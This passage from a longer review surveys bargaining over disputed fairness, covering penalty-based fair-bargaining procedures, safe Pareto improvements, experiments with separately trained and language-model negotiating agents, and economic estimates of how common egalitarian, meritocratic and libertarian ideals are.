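Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities p and q. Their payoffs are 2q − p and 2p − q, so each gets 1 if both fully cooperate and 0 if both defect. If each player objects only to getting less than the other, the fair sets overlap where p = q, and the procedure leads to full cooperation.

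In a second example, each player thinks it should cooperate 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates. This would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. Each will accept less than 1.1 if the other loses at least 0.1 units for every unit it gives up. For player 1, that means

p ≤ (40q + 23)/70,

and player 2's condition is the mirror image. The best outcome both accept is p = q = 23/30, where each gets about 0.77. Armstrong's rule would give them 0.8 each. Most of the loss compared with full cooperation therefore comes from the disagreement itself, and the penalty adds only a little.

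The procedure gives less protection than its name suggests. In a third example, player 2 always cooperates and considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates. Player 1 may then cooperate, giving (1, 1), or defect, giving (2, −1). Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal among those the players accept, and the procedure chooses between them arbitrarily. Player 2 may end up worse off than under mutual defection, even though it does not count as exploited by its own standard.

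### Recovering the lost value

A comment under Yudkowsky's post suggests adding a third agent to use what would otherwise be wasted. When two agents disagree, each gets what the other considers fair, and the third gets the rest. For example, a third laboratory could use the 12 hours that A and B waste under Armstrong's rule. But A or B might secretly arrange to share the third laboratory's gain. The idea also fails when all the available agents have to make one deal together.

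Another approach is to make failure less harmful while everyone keeps bargaining as before. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves nobody worse off, whatever strategies they started with. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Oesterheld and Conitzer formalized it in 2022.

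DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, describes two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a half share for its own values. The other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get that share. Both could keep these demands but agree that, if they clash, each will try to seize control without using the device. This would make failure less destructive, but they would still disagree about the fair division.

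The parties may also disagree about which improvement over fighting to adopt. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that if fighting is harmful enough to both sides, either side can propose taking everything, and both would still be better off than if they fought. They then have to bargain over which proposal to accept.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) offer a partial solution. Each player submits a program that can read the other's. The programs compute the outcome of the players' original strategies, then compare the sets of improvements on it that each would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs choose a Pareto-optimal outcome from the overlap. Otherwise they carry out the original strategies.

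In one example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting, and the three possible slots give their employers payoffs of (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1). If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues find that, given certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player always expects to do at least as well with a program that accepts a particular fallback. The fallback guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff they get in any Pareto-optimal outcome, which is 1 here. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) presents this as a way to avoid disasters such as wars between great powers.

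The reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's. You can safely offer a fallback if it gives the other side no more than it would get by conceding everything, because the other side then gains nothing by forcing you to use it.

However, the guarantee can be weak. The laboratories' Pareto-optimal outcomes run from (40, 40) to (120, 0), so A is sure of only 40 units and B of none. In Yudkowsky's Prisoner's Dilemma, the lowest Pareto-optimal payoff is 0 for each player, below the 8 they get without a deal. The result matters most when failing to agree is worse than surrendering, as it can be in a war.

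The published algorithm also needs repair, because a player offers the fallback even to opponents who respond by bargaining harder, so those opponents risk little by doing so. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional will solve this but has not yet confirmed it formally. The proof also assumes that the players commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. And if people know that failing to agree will do them little harm, they may raise their demands from the start. One option in the agenda is to require an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. This addresses the same worry about exploitation that led Yudkowsky to propose penalties.

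Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, replace the original game with one that has the same strategic structure but better payoffs. In their version of Chicken, the players get −9 each if they crash and 3 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player loses and gets 1, while the winner gets 5. The players agree to choose between symbolic moves instead, and to act so that every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. They now get −2 each if they crash and 4 each if both swerve, while the loser gets 3 and the winner still gets 5. Neither player has to say who would have won the original game, because every result is at least as good for both as the one it replaces.

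Some of these payoffs require the players to transfer utility to each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that commitments to destroy utility allow some new improvements, and that selling an outsider a contract tied to the result allows many more. In randomly generated games, their additions considerably increased both how often an improvement existed and its size.

### Where the fair point comes from

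A commenter points out that the two players' payoffs have no common unit, so the equal numbers in Yudkowsky's (12, 12) outcome don't show that the split is even. Yudkowsky accepts this and assumes a "magical" rule that identifies the fair outcome.

The objection doesn't undermine the principle, because the principle compares each side's payoff only with its own payoff at the fair point. Units do matter for choosing the fair point, and a penalty such as 0.1 must change with the units. A commenter proposes the Nash solution as the only reasonable rule that doesn't depend on units, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is another.

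Yudkowsky hoped that learning how to implement a fair rule would reveal what the rule should be. The work of Garrabrant and colleagues gives this hope little support, because their procedure allows a very wide range of fair sets, including that of a player who will accept anything.

The policy treats extreme views of fairness the same as moderate ones. If a proposer sincerely considers 9 of the 10 units fair, random refusal destroys about 46 percent of the total on average. A commenter on Samin's post worries that ideas of fairness may be this far apart in complicated negotiations, where the policy could lose almost as much as never giving in. Agents could revise their views after repeated refusals, but others could then exploit them by refusing often. Trained agents in experiments face a similar tension between being flexible and avoiding exploitation.

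People can lie about their payoffs as well as about what they think is fair. Armstrong's *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013) shows that a liar who knows everyone's preferences can manipulate both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The liar picks any available option that both sides prefer to no deal and claims to prefer no deal to all the others, so the rule can choose nothing else. *Lying in negotiations* adds that giving up Pareto-optimality doesn't by itself prevent this. Yudkowsky's penalties work only if an agent can tell what the other side really gains and loses. Samin advises someone who has no idea of a threatener's payoffs never to give in.

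With more than two parties, it is no longer obvious who has to lose. If B demands too much from A and the deal also benefits C, should A insist that both lose or only B? Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an acceptable outcome exists for any number of players, but their method of choosing among such outcomes can fail. *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* adds a bystander to the Prisoner's Dilemma who has no actions and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. Anything that raises the players' total hurts the bystander, so every outcome is Pareto-optimal. The method could therefore select mutual defection, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation and neither would consider it unfair.

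## Learning agents trained on different welfare functions

Yudkowsky's agents can read each other's code, but agents that learn from experience are harder to inspect, and their developers may never have spoken to each other. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies developers who train their agents separately and then deploy them where the agents will meet, as two companies might with software that negotiates on their behalf. If each company trains its agent to maximise the welfare function it considers fair, the agents can fail to cooperate even though neither is trying to take advantage of the other.

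Researchers had mostly tested their methods for training cooperative agents on games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one outcome looks cooperative. Stastny and colleagues wanted games with several such outcomes, over which the two sides have conflicting preferences.

### Why asymmetry matters

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but may prefer different composers. If they choose different concerts, both get 0. The table shows what they get if they choose the same one. In the first version, neither cares which concert it is.

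| Version | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Symmetric | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Asymmetric | (4, 1) | (2, 2) |

In the symmetric version, the obvious fair solution is to toss a coin that both players can see, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. No other arrangement has a higher total, and the shares are equal. The coin toss is optimal under every impartial welfare function, meaning one whose score stays the same if the two players swap payoffs.

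In the asymmetric version, the criteria lead to different choices. The utilitarian criterion selects Bach, because the total payoff is 5 instead of 4. The egalitarian criterion selects Stravinsky, because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash criterion selects a fair coin toss between the two concerts, which gives average payoffs of (3, 1.5). Their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also (3, 1.5), which gives each player three-quarters of its maximum payoff.

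Impartiality still rules out some demands. Suppose the two concerts were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial welfare function scores (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and both players do better at (15, 10) than at (11, 1). Any impartial function that counts a gain for everyone as an improvement therefore ranks (15, 10) first, so a developer whose agent insists on (1, 11) can't defend that demand with an impartial principle. The same test doesn't settle the asymmetric game in the table, because swapping (4, 1) gives (1, 4), which is better than (2, 2) for one player and worse for the other.

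### Separate training in four games

Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four games by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

| Game | What the players do | Competing fair outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or defect in each round | No |
| Coin Game | Collect coins on a grid, gaining 1 for any coin and losing 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour | No |
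| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Choose a concert in each round | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Collect some coins together and others alone | Yes |

In the last game, the players get the highest total by always collecting the shared coins, but one player benefits more from them. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the other player would sometimes take a coin alone.

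One training method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), has no explicit welfare function. A LOLA agent accounts for how changes in its own behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. The other method, amTFT(w), is a form of tit-for-tat. The developer supplies a welfare function, w, and the agent learns one policy that maximises w and another that punishes an opponent for defecting. The experiments used the utilitarian function and an inequality-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

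The researchers compared self-play, in which agents meet the partners they trained with, with cross-play, in which they meet agents from other training runs. Cross-play is the relevant test for developers who work separately.

To compare results across games, they gave each outcome a normalised score:

score = the highest value, over the welfare functions w in the experiment, of [w(outcome) − w(no deal)] / [w(best outcome) − w(no deal)].

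At (2, 2), for example, the agents get full marks because no outcome is better under the inequality-averse function, even though the total is only 80 percent of the maximum. Grading all the agents by the total would have assumed an answer to the question on which they disagree. However, the score is generous because an outcome has to satisfy only one of the functions. A high score therefore doesn't mean that both developers would be happy with the outcome.

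In the two games with a single cooperative outcome, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the other two games, scores fell a little when the agents had the same welfare function and a lot when they had different ones. An earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, gives the average payoffs in repeated Bach or Stravinsky.

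| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequality-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One utilitarian, one inequality-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agents in the last row always fail to coordinate, because the utilitarian agent always goes to Bach and the inequality-averse agent always goes to Stravinsky. This happens regardless of which player has which function, so they fail even when each player is at the concert that the other prefers.

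The LOLA results are in some ways more worrying, because nobody gave those agents a fairness criterion. Almost every training run settled near (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), the outcomes that maximise the utilitarian, Nash and inequality-averse functions respectively. Agents from different runs had learned different conventions by accident, and pairing them roughly halved their payoffs.

The evidence from the coin games is weaker. In the asymmetric version, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian agents, so the researchers used the label "utilitarian" for those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome. Pairing agents with different labels therefore tested very little. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including those in which no agent learned to pick up coins.

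### Checking for disagreement before punishing

The amTFT(w) agents failed for different reasons in the two bargaining games. In Bach or Stravinsky, they didn't count an opponent's going to the other concert as defection, and they had no other way to respond to it. In the coin game, they sometimes treated an opponent's attempt to follow an impartial welfare function as defection and punished it.

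Stastny and colleagues therefore gave the agent a set of welfare functions, W, instead of one. The new agent, amTFT(W), starts with one function from the set. If it finds that its opponent is following a different welfare function, it draws again at random from its own set. It punishes only if the opponent's behaviour looks like real defection. They call such a policy norm-adaptive because it can follow different norms in different circumstances.

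In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common. The table shows the normalised scores in the asymmetric coin game.

| First player accepts | Second player accepts utilitarian | Second player accepts inequality-averse | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
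| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian first player and an inequality-averse second player score only 0.12. The score rises to at least 0.69 if either player accepts both welfare functions, and to 0.92 if the players swap functions. This is probably because one player earns more from the shared coins. When that player is utilitarian and the other is inequality-averse, each insists on the function that favours it. After the swap, each accepts the other getting more. Agents in this game can therefore cooperate without sharing a welfare function, provided neither has a function that favours it.

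Stastny and colleagues argue that an agent can add welfare functions to its set without making either player worse off, and that the risk of failure gives it a reason to do so. The first row of the table fits this argument less well, because two utilitarian players score 0.82, but the score falls to 0.69 if the second also accepts the inequality-averse function. A flexible agent may sometimes misread a partner it already agrees with.

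### The cost of being flexible

An agent that accepts either welfare function will end up following the inequality-averse one if its opponent accepts nothing else. Yudkowsky's agents would make the opponent lose something by insisting on this, but amTFT(W) imposes no such loss. Developers who foresee this have a reason to train agents that accept only the function those developers prefer.

The working draft shows the incentive in a simple protocol for the game Bach or Stravinsky. Each agent announces which welfare functions it accepts. If the lists overlap, the agents pick a shared function at random. Otherwise, they use their default policies.

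| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts inequality-averse | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Either | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

If both players will accept either function, player 1 gets 3 on average and player 2 gets 1.5. Player 1 can then get 4 by accepting only the utilitarian function, and player 2 can get 2 by accepting only the inequality-averse one. If both do this, they get nothing. Choosing whether to accept one function or both is therefore a game of Chicken. In a pure coordination game, however, a player loses nothing by accepting every function, because neither player cares which outcome they choose.

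The 2021 paper also shows that better engineering can't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a pair of utilitarian policies is a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (4, 1), and a pair of egalitarian policies is a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2). If a utilitarian player 1 meets an egalitarian player 2, player 1 can't get more than 2. Otherwise, player 1 in the egalitarian pair would gain by switching to the utilitarian policy, and that pair wouldn't be an equilibrium. The same reasoning limits player 2 to 1, so their payoffs can be at most (2, 1), which is also what Armstrong's rule would give them. An agent that does better than this against opponents with other views must have given up its equilibrium policy, which makes it exploitable. Agents can also do much worse if each responds to any deviation with permanent punishment, because they can end up punishing each other indefinitely.

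The experiments assume that both agents know the rules of the game and each other's rewards. Real developers may train their agents in different simulators and may have reasons to misreport what they want. amTFT(W) also depends on a short list of welfare functions that the developer writes in advance, with fixed rules for switching between them. The method can't handle disagreements about facts. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate about which principles to use, for example by debating the axioms behind different bargaining solutions.

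Stastny and colleagues also assume that developers are reasonable enough not to demand outcomes that no impartial welfare function would recommend. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) drops the assumption that bargainers will settle on an equilibrium or share a bargaining solution. In this model, agents can commit to rules before bargaining begins. One agent might commit to demanding everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise to accepting no less than half. Agents can also commit to impartiality. For example, a developer could write it into the document that specifies how its model should behave and let outsiders audit that document. The other side would then know that its opponent was reasonable, which Stastny and colleagues have to assume.

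### Language models with different norms

The 2021 agents were small networks trained for a single game. More recent experiments use large language models, whose ideas of fairness come from their general training and vary between models. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had models play both roles in the ultimatum game, varying the stakes and whether the opponent was a human or an AI. Some models came close to maximising their own payoff, while others behaved more like people or were altruistic. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah told several leading models to allocate resources fairly, and the models tended to favour raising collective welfare over spreading the benefits equally. A user who thinks "fair" means "equal" could therefore end up with an agent that applies a different standard.

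In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of models can agree on a principle for distributing income. They repeated an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which groups of five students had to choose a principle unanimously before they knew their own place in the distribution. The options were to maximise the lowest income, the average income, or the average income subject to either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on inequality.

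| Groups | Highest minimum | Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | Another principle | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 of 34 | 23 | 3 | 7 |
| AI agents, main comparison | 0 of 33 | 29 | 1 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 14 of 33 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| US models | 4 of 33 | 21 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents with English personas | 0 of 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents with Mandarin personas | 1 of 34 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
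| Agents with Spanish personas | 0 of 34 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

In the main comparison, the AI groups reached agreement more often than the student groups, but with so few groups the difference could be due to chance. The choice of model seems to matter more. Groups of Chinese models chose the highest minimum 14 times out of 33, compared with 4 for US models. When the agents' personas were written in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree. Two developers could therefore deploy agents with different views of fairness just by choosing different models or languages, much as the LOLA agents acquired different conventions from separate training runs.

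### Easy agreement and poor deals

Language models that can talk to each other rarely fail as completely as the 2021 agents did. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), pairs of models told to be fair, greedy or selfless bargained in an ultimatum game. Two fair models always reached a deal. A greedy proposer and a selfless responder reached one 95 percent of the time, and even two greedy models did so 93.7 percent of the time.

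*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and agents that use Bayesian statistics to calculate their best move in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents often rejected offers, while people made concessions for the sake of fairness. The language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers. Total gains could look similar despite these differences, so a developer who checks only the totals could miss how readily an agent concedes.

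This makes such agents exploitable, and knowing what the other side wants doesn't seem to protect them. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models worked out their partner's preferences early and accurately but did not reliably use them to get a better deal. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement. In the terms of the 2021 paper, these agents are very flexible, and an opponent could exploit that just by opening with a large demand.

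The deals they reach are also often poor for both sides. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models as buyers and sellers in 160 negotiations. Claude's agreements were close to Pareto-optimal in 21.2 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.4's in 14.5 percent. Only about 8 percent of either model's agreements were also fair. An agreement counted as fair if the product of the two sides' payoffs, as fractions of the total available, was at least 0.2. If the two sides split the whole total, the smaller share must be at least about 28 percent. Unlike the normalised score, this test uses one fairness criterion fixed in advance, so an agent that follows a different one could fail it.

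An equal split is a natural choice in a symmetric game, but models also choose it in asymmetric games where it suits nobody. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents shared resources that they needed for different projects. Both agents asked for the same amount of a resource in 12.5 percent of rounds, and 48.8 percent of those rounds ended with an outcome that could have been better. This doesn't show that the equal requests caused the losses, but the agents often settled on equal amounts without asking what the other side needed.

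Without communication, even copies of the same model can fail to coordinate when they prefer different outcomes. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same model played one-shot games, knowing that they faced a copy. They did better than the Nash equilibrium benchmark in most two-player games, but open-weight models did worse than it in battle of the sexes, an older name for Bach or Stravinsky.

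In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents debate for three rounds how to allocate intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. To give the first agent an explicit view of fairness, they supplied it with documents describing one of six ethical frameworks. The second agent either had no framework or had instructions to discriminate by characteristics such as age, race and income. The experiment had 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 patient groups, six frameworks and two kinds of opponent.

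The first agent often failed to do what its framework required. It scored 5.17 on expected survival, the utilitarian measure, with utilitarian documents, but 5.54 with prioritarian documents, which give extra weight to helping disadvantaged people. On the Rawlsian measure, the share of needs met for the worst-served patient, it scored 0.668 with Rawlsian documents and 0.743 with prioritarian ones against the neutral opponent. Telling a language model which viewpoint to hold is evidently much less reliable than training an agent on a welfare function.

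Chaki and colleagues argue that fairness emerged from the debate, because the agents' joint allocation could meet standards that neither had met alone. Their scores offer limited support for this. Each agent submitted its own final allocation, and these could remain far apart. Against the biased opponent, the Rawlsian agent scored 0.593, while the opponent's own allocation scored 0.061. The Rawlsian agent scored 0.668 against the neutral opponent, so it had also moved away from its own standard when facing the biased one. This may be a compromise, as Chaki and colleagues suggest, but the score could also fall if the biased opponent exploited a flexible agent. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a need as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource.

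*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) comes closer to the deliberating agents that Stastny and colleagues proposed. It trains language models on 25 pairs of conflicting personas. One persona, for instance, avoids every risk even when that leads to a worse result. A separate model judges whether both sides have explicitly accepted the same plan, so an unfair plan could pass. Chaki and colleagues point out that both negotiators come from the same model, so the training resembles self-play, in which the 2021 agents had also cooperated.

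## Estimating how many people hold each fairness ideal

Stastny and colleagues chose their agents' welfare functions, so they knew what each agent counted as fair. Economists who study people have to infer this from behaviour, which can have more than one motive. Someone who keeps most of a shared sum may be greedy, or may believe that they earned it. Since the 2000s, economists have run experiments to try to separate these motives and estimate how common each view of fairness is.

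### Inequality aversion

The best-known single-criterion model in this field is the theory of inequality aversion that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If two people receive x₁ and x₂, the first person's utility is

x₁ − α max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

The number α measures how much the person dislikes being behind, and β measures how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1 and no larger than α. Both numbers can differ between people, and both are zero for a selfish person, but the model uses equality as the criterion of fairness for everyone.

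The model explains why people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. If a responder with an α of 1 accepts 3 units out of 10, the proposer gets 4 more than the responder, so the offer is worth 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than getting nothing. Accepting 4 units leaves a gap of 2 and is worth 4 − 2 = 2. In the dictator game, where one person divides the money and the other has no say, each unit given away costs the dictator 1 and narrows the gap by 2. A dictator therefore splits the money equally if β is above one half and keeps all of it if β is below that.

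Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, note that the early evidence for the model came from games in which nobody had earned the money. All the common views of fairness recommend an equal split in that case, so the games could not show whether people value equality in itself. Opinion research can leave the same question open. UZH News, citing recent work by Fehr and others, reports that about 80 percent of people in Switzerland take a negative view of social disparities, but some of them may object to inequality only because they think it is undeserved.

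### Three ideals and a markup

Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, studied money that people had produced. In their model, person i invests qᵢ, and a rate of return aᵢ turns this into aᵢqᵢ. Two people's production adds up to X, and each proposes an amount y to keep, leaving X − y for the other. The proposer's utility is

V = γy − β(y − m)²/(2X),

where m is the amount the proposer considers fair for themselves, γ is the weight on money and β is the weight on fairness. (This β is different from Fehr and Schmidt's.) Because the penalty depends on the square of the departure from m, small departures cost little and large ones cost a lot. Unless the proposer wants to keep everything, the best proposal is

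y* = m + γX/β.

People thus take what they consider fair plus a markup, which is larger for those who care less about fairness.

The amount m depends on which of three fairness ideals the person holds. Suppose person 1 invests 200 at a return of 4 and produces 800, while person 2 invests 100 at a return of 2 and produces 200.

| Ideal | What justifies unequal shares | Person 1's fair share | In the example |
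|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing | X/2 | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Investment | q₁X/(q₁ + q₂) | 667 |
| Libertarian | Investment and rate of return | a₁q₁ | 800 |

Strict egalitarians think everyone should get an equal share, which is the ideal that everyone holds in models of inequality aversion. Liberal egalitarians think people's shares should depend on how much they chose to invest, but not on a rate of return they could not choose. Libertarians think people should keep whatever they produced.

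If person 1 keeps 800, an observer cannot tell whether person 1 is a libertarian with no markup, a liberal egalitarian with a markup of 13 percent of the total, or a strict egalitarian with a markup of 30 percent. A second decision can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose person 1 now invests 100 and the other person invests 200, both at a return of 4, so that the total is 1,200. With the same percentage markups, the libertarian keeps 400, the liberal egalitarian 560 and the strict egalitarian 960.

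### The experiment

The participants were 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each received 300 kroner, about $50, and a randomly chosen rate of return that either doubled or quadrupled any investment. They could put 0, 100 or 200 kroner into each of two games and kept whatever they did not invest. Eighty-five invested the full amount.

Each game then became a dictator game with production, in which the students learned how much they and an anonymous partner had invested and at what returns, and proposed a division of the total. For each student, a random draw selected one of the two games and one of the two proposals in it, and that proposal determined the student's payment. After a software fault spoiled one pair's data, the researchers had 190 decisions to analyse.

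The average offer was 27 percent of the total, but averages don't show which ideals people hold. In the example above, two libertarians acting only on principle would offer each other 200 and 800, and two liberal egalitarians would offer 333 and 667. The average is 500 for both pairs, and also for two strict egalitarians. Under each ideal, the two players' fair shares add up to the total, so the average fair offer is always half.

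The researchers therefore looked at how offers changed with investments and returns.

| Rates of return | Investments | Decisions | What the ideals recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 44 | All three recommend an equal split |
| Same | Different | 50 | Only strict egalitarians want an equal split |
| Different | Same | 54 | Only libertarians want an unequal split |
| Different | Different | 42 | The ideals generally all differ |

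The last row has an exception. If one student invests 100 at a return of 4 and the other invests 200 at a return of 2, both produce 400. Strict egalitarians and libertarians then agree on an equal split, while liberal egalitarians would give the second student two-thirds.

### The estimates

Seventy-five of the 96 students offered less than any of the three ideals required, so the researchers could not reliably tell which ideal each student held. Instead, they estimated the share of the whole group holding each ideal by finding the mix of ideals and the spread of β that made the observed choices most probable. The model also allows for random variation in each choice. To test whether the model needed all three ideals, the researchers removed each one in turn.

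| Ideals in the model | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian | Log likelihood | Median markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 43.5% | 38.1% | 18.4% | −337.6 | 13% |
| No strict egalitarians | – | 72.5% | 27.5% | −368.0 | 25% |
| No liberal egalitarians | 67.4% | – | 32.6% | −367.0 | 25% |
| No libertarians | 51.3% | 48.7% | – | −350.7 | 23% |

A log likelihood closer to zero means a better fit. Removing the libertarians from the model worsens the fit least, but even that makes the students' choices about 500,000 times less probable. An additional ideal would not improve the fit this much by chance, so this is strong evidence that the students disagreed about fairness.

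The exact shares are much less certain. The standard errors are 9 percentage points for each egalitarian ideal and 7 for the libertarian one, so the true share of strict egalitarians could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 61 percent. The experiment does not establish whether strict egalitarians outnumbered liberal egalitarians.

The last column, calculated from the published estimates, gives the markup of a student with the median β as a percentage of the total. This markup roughly doubles when any ideal is left out. In a model without libertarians, for example, a libertarian who keeps 800 has to be classified as an egalitarian who does not care much about fairness. Leaving out ideals therefore makes some disagreement about fairness look like selfishness, and this probably happens more often in a model with only one ideal.

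The students also differed a good deal in selfishness. About 35 percent gave fairness so little weight that their best choice was to keep everything, another 35 percent acted mostly on their ideal, and the rest were in between. This is why the model's estimated share of strict egalitarians (43.5 percent) is higher than the share of equal offers (27 percent).

### Do people choose the ideal that suits them?

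The model assumes that each student has one ideal and applies it in both games. But a student might be a libertarian when their own return is high and an egalitarian when it is low, which Cappelen and colleagues call moral wriggling. They calculate that in the 146 decisions where the ideals could imply different divisions, a student who always chose the most favourable ideal could claim an average of 59.3 percent of the total, compared with 50 percent in the other 44 decisions.

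The students asked for 73 percent when there was room for wriggling and 71 percent when there was none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model also fitted students with high and low returns about equally well, which would be surprising if most had adopted an ideal to suit their return. Both results make widespread opportunism unlikely. But with so few decisions, the tests could have missed a minority who wriggled, and Cappelen and colleagues do not rule that out.

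The result may be compatible with the strike experiments, in which negotiators' ideas of fairness favoured their own side. The students knew exactly who had invested what, and at what return, so they had fewer facts to interpret in their own favour. A 40-minute experiment also cannot show whether somebody adopted their ideal years earlier because it suited their position in life.

Almås and colleagues review some evidence that this happens. Norwegian 15-year-olds from families with low income and little education were more often egalitarian than other teenagers, but they were no more selfish when dividing money between themselves and someone else. In a laboratory experiment by Cassar and Klein (2019), people who had lost a tournament later redistributed more money to losers in similar situations.

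### Impartial spectators

Later studies mostly remove self-interest by asking people to divide money between others. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) paired 1,334 online workers and initially gave one worker in each pair $6 and the other nothing. About 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians, acting as spectators, then each decided whether to redistribute the money within one real pair.

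The researchers randomly gave each spectator one of three situations. In the first, a lottery decided who got the $6. In the second, the more productive worker got it. In the third, a lottery again decided, but half of any money the spectator moved was lost.

Each spectator made only one choice, so the researchers estimated the mix of ideals by comparing groups. Suppose 30 percent of spectators accept inequality that comes from luck and 75 percent accept inequality that comes from productivity. The 30 percent are libertarians, and the 45-point difference is the share of meritocrats, who accept inequality from productivity but not from luck. Spectators who split the money equally even when one worker is more productive are egalitarians.

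By this method, 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians were meritocrats. The countries differed more in the other two groups, with more libertarians in the United States and more egalitarians in Norway. Spectators' choices produced an average Gini coefficient of 0.43 in the United States and 0.24 in Norway. The cost of redistribution made almost no difference in either country.

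### Sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* extended the experiment to 60 countries and appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. In the study's early results, the average Gini coefficient was 0.26 higher when inequality came from performance instead of luck. Making redistribution costly raised it by only 0.05.

Norwegian spectators accepted the least inequality from luck and Chinese spectators the most. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* (2026), most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. Meritocrats were more common in richer countries. Their share was similar in Norway and the United States, so a researcher who had studied only those two countries could easily have mistaken meritocracy for a universal norm.

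These differences may start early. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, says that adults in China accepted almost as much luck-based inequality between five-year-olds as between adults, while Norwegians accepted practically none between children. He also warns that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, since people in some cultures see a meaning in everything that happens. Some spectators classified as libertarians in the study may therefore not regard a lottery result as mere luck.

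### How the method changes the mix

Comparing groups cannot show which ideal a particular person holds. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, had each of 1,975 Americans decide both a luck case and a merit case. The table compares their results with the 2007 estimates and with a study summarised in IPSP's *Value in equality* (2025). That study classified people by whether they wanted to redistribute final outcomes, initial opportunities or nothing.

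| Study | Egalitarian | Meritocratic or liberal egalitarian | Libertarian | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and colleagues | 43.5% | 38.1% | 18.4% | Not allowed |
| Harrs and Sterba | 11.9% | 49.7% | 5.3% | 33.1% |
| IPSP | 25.6% | 38.7% | 35.2% | – |

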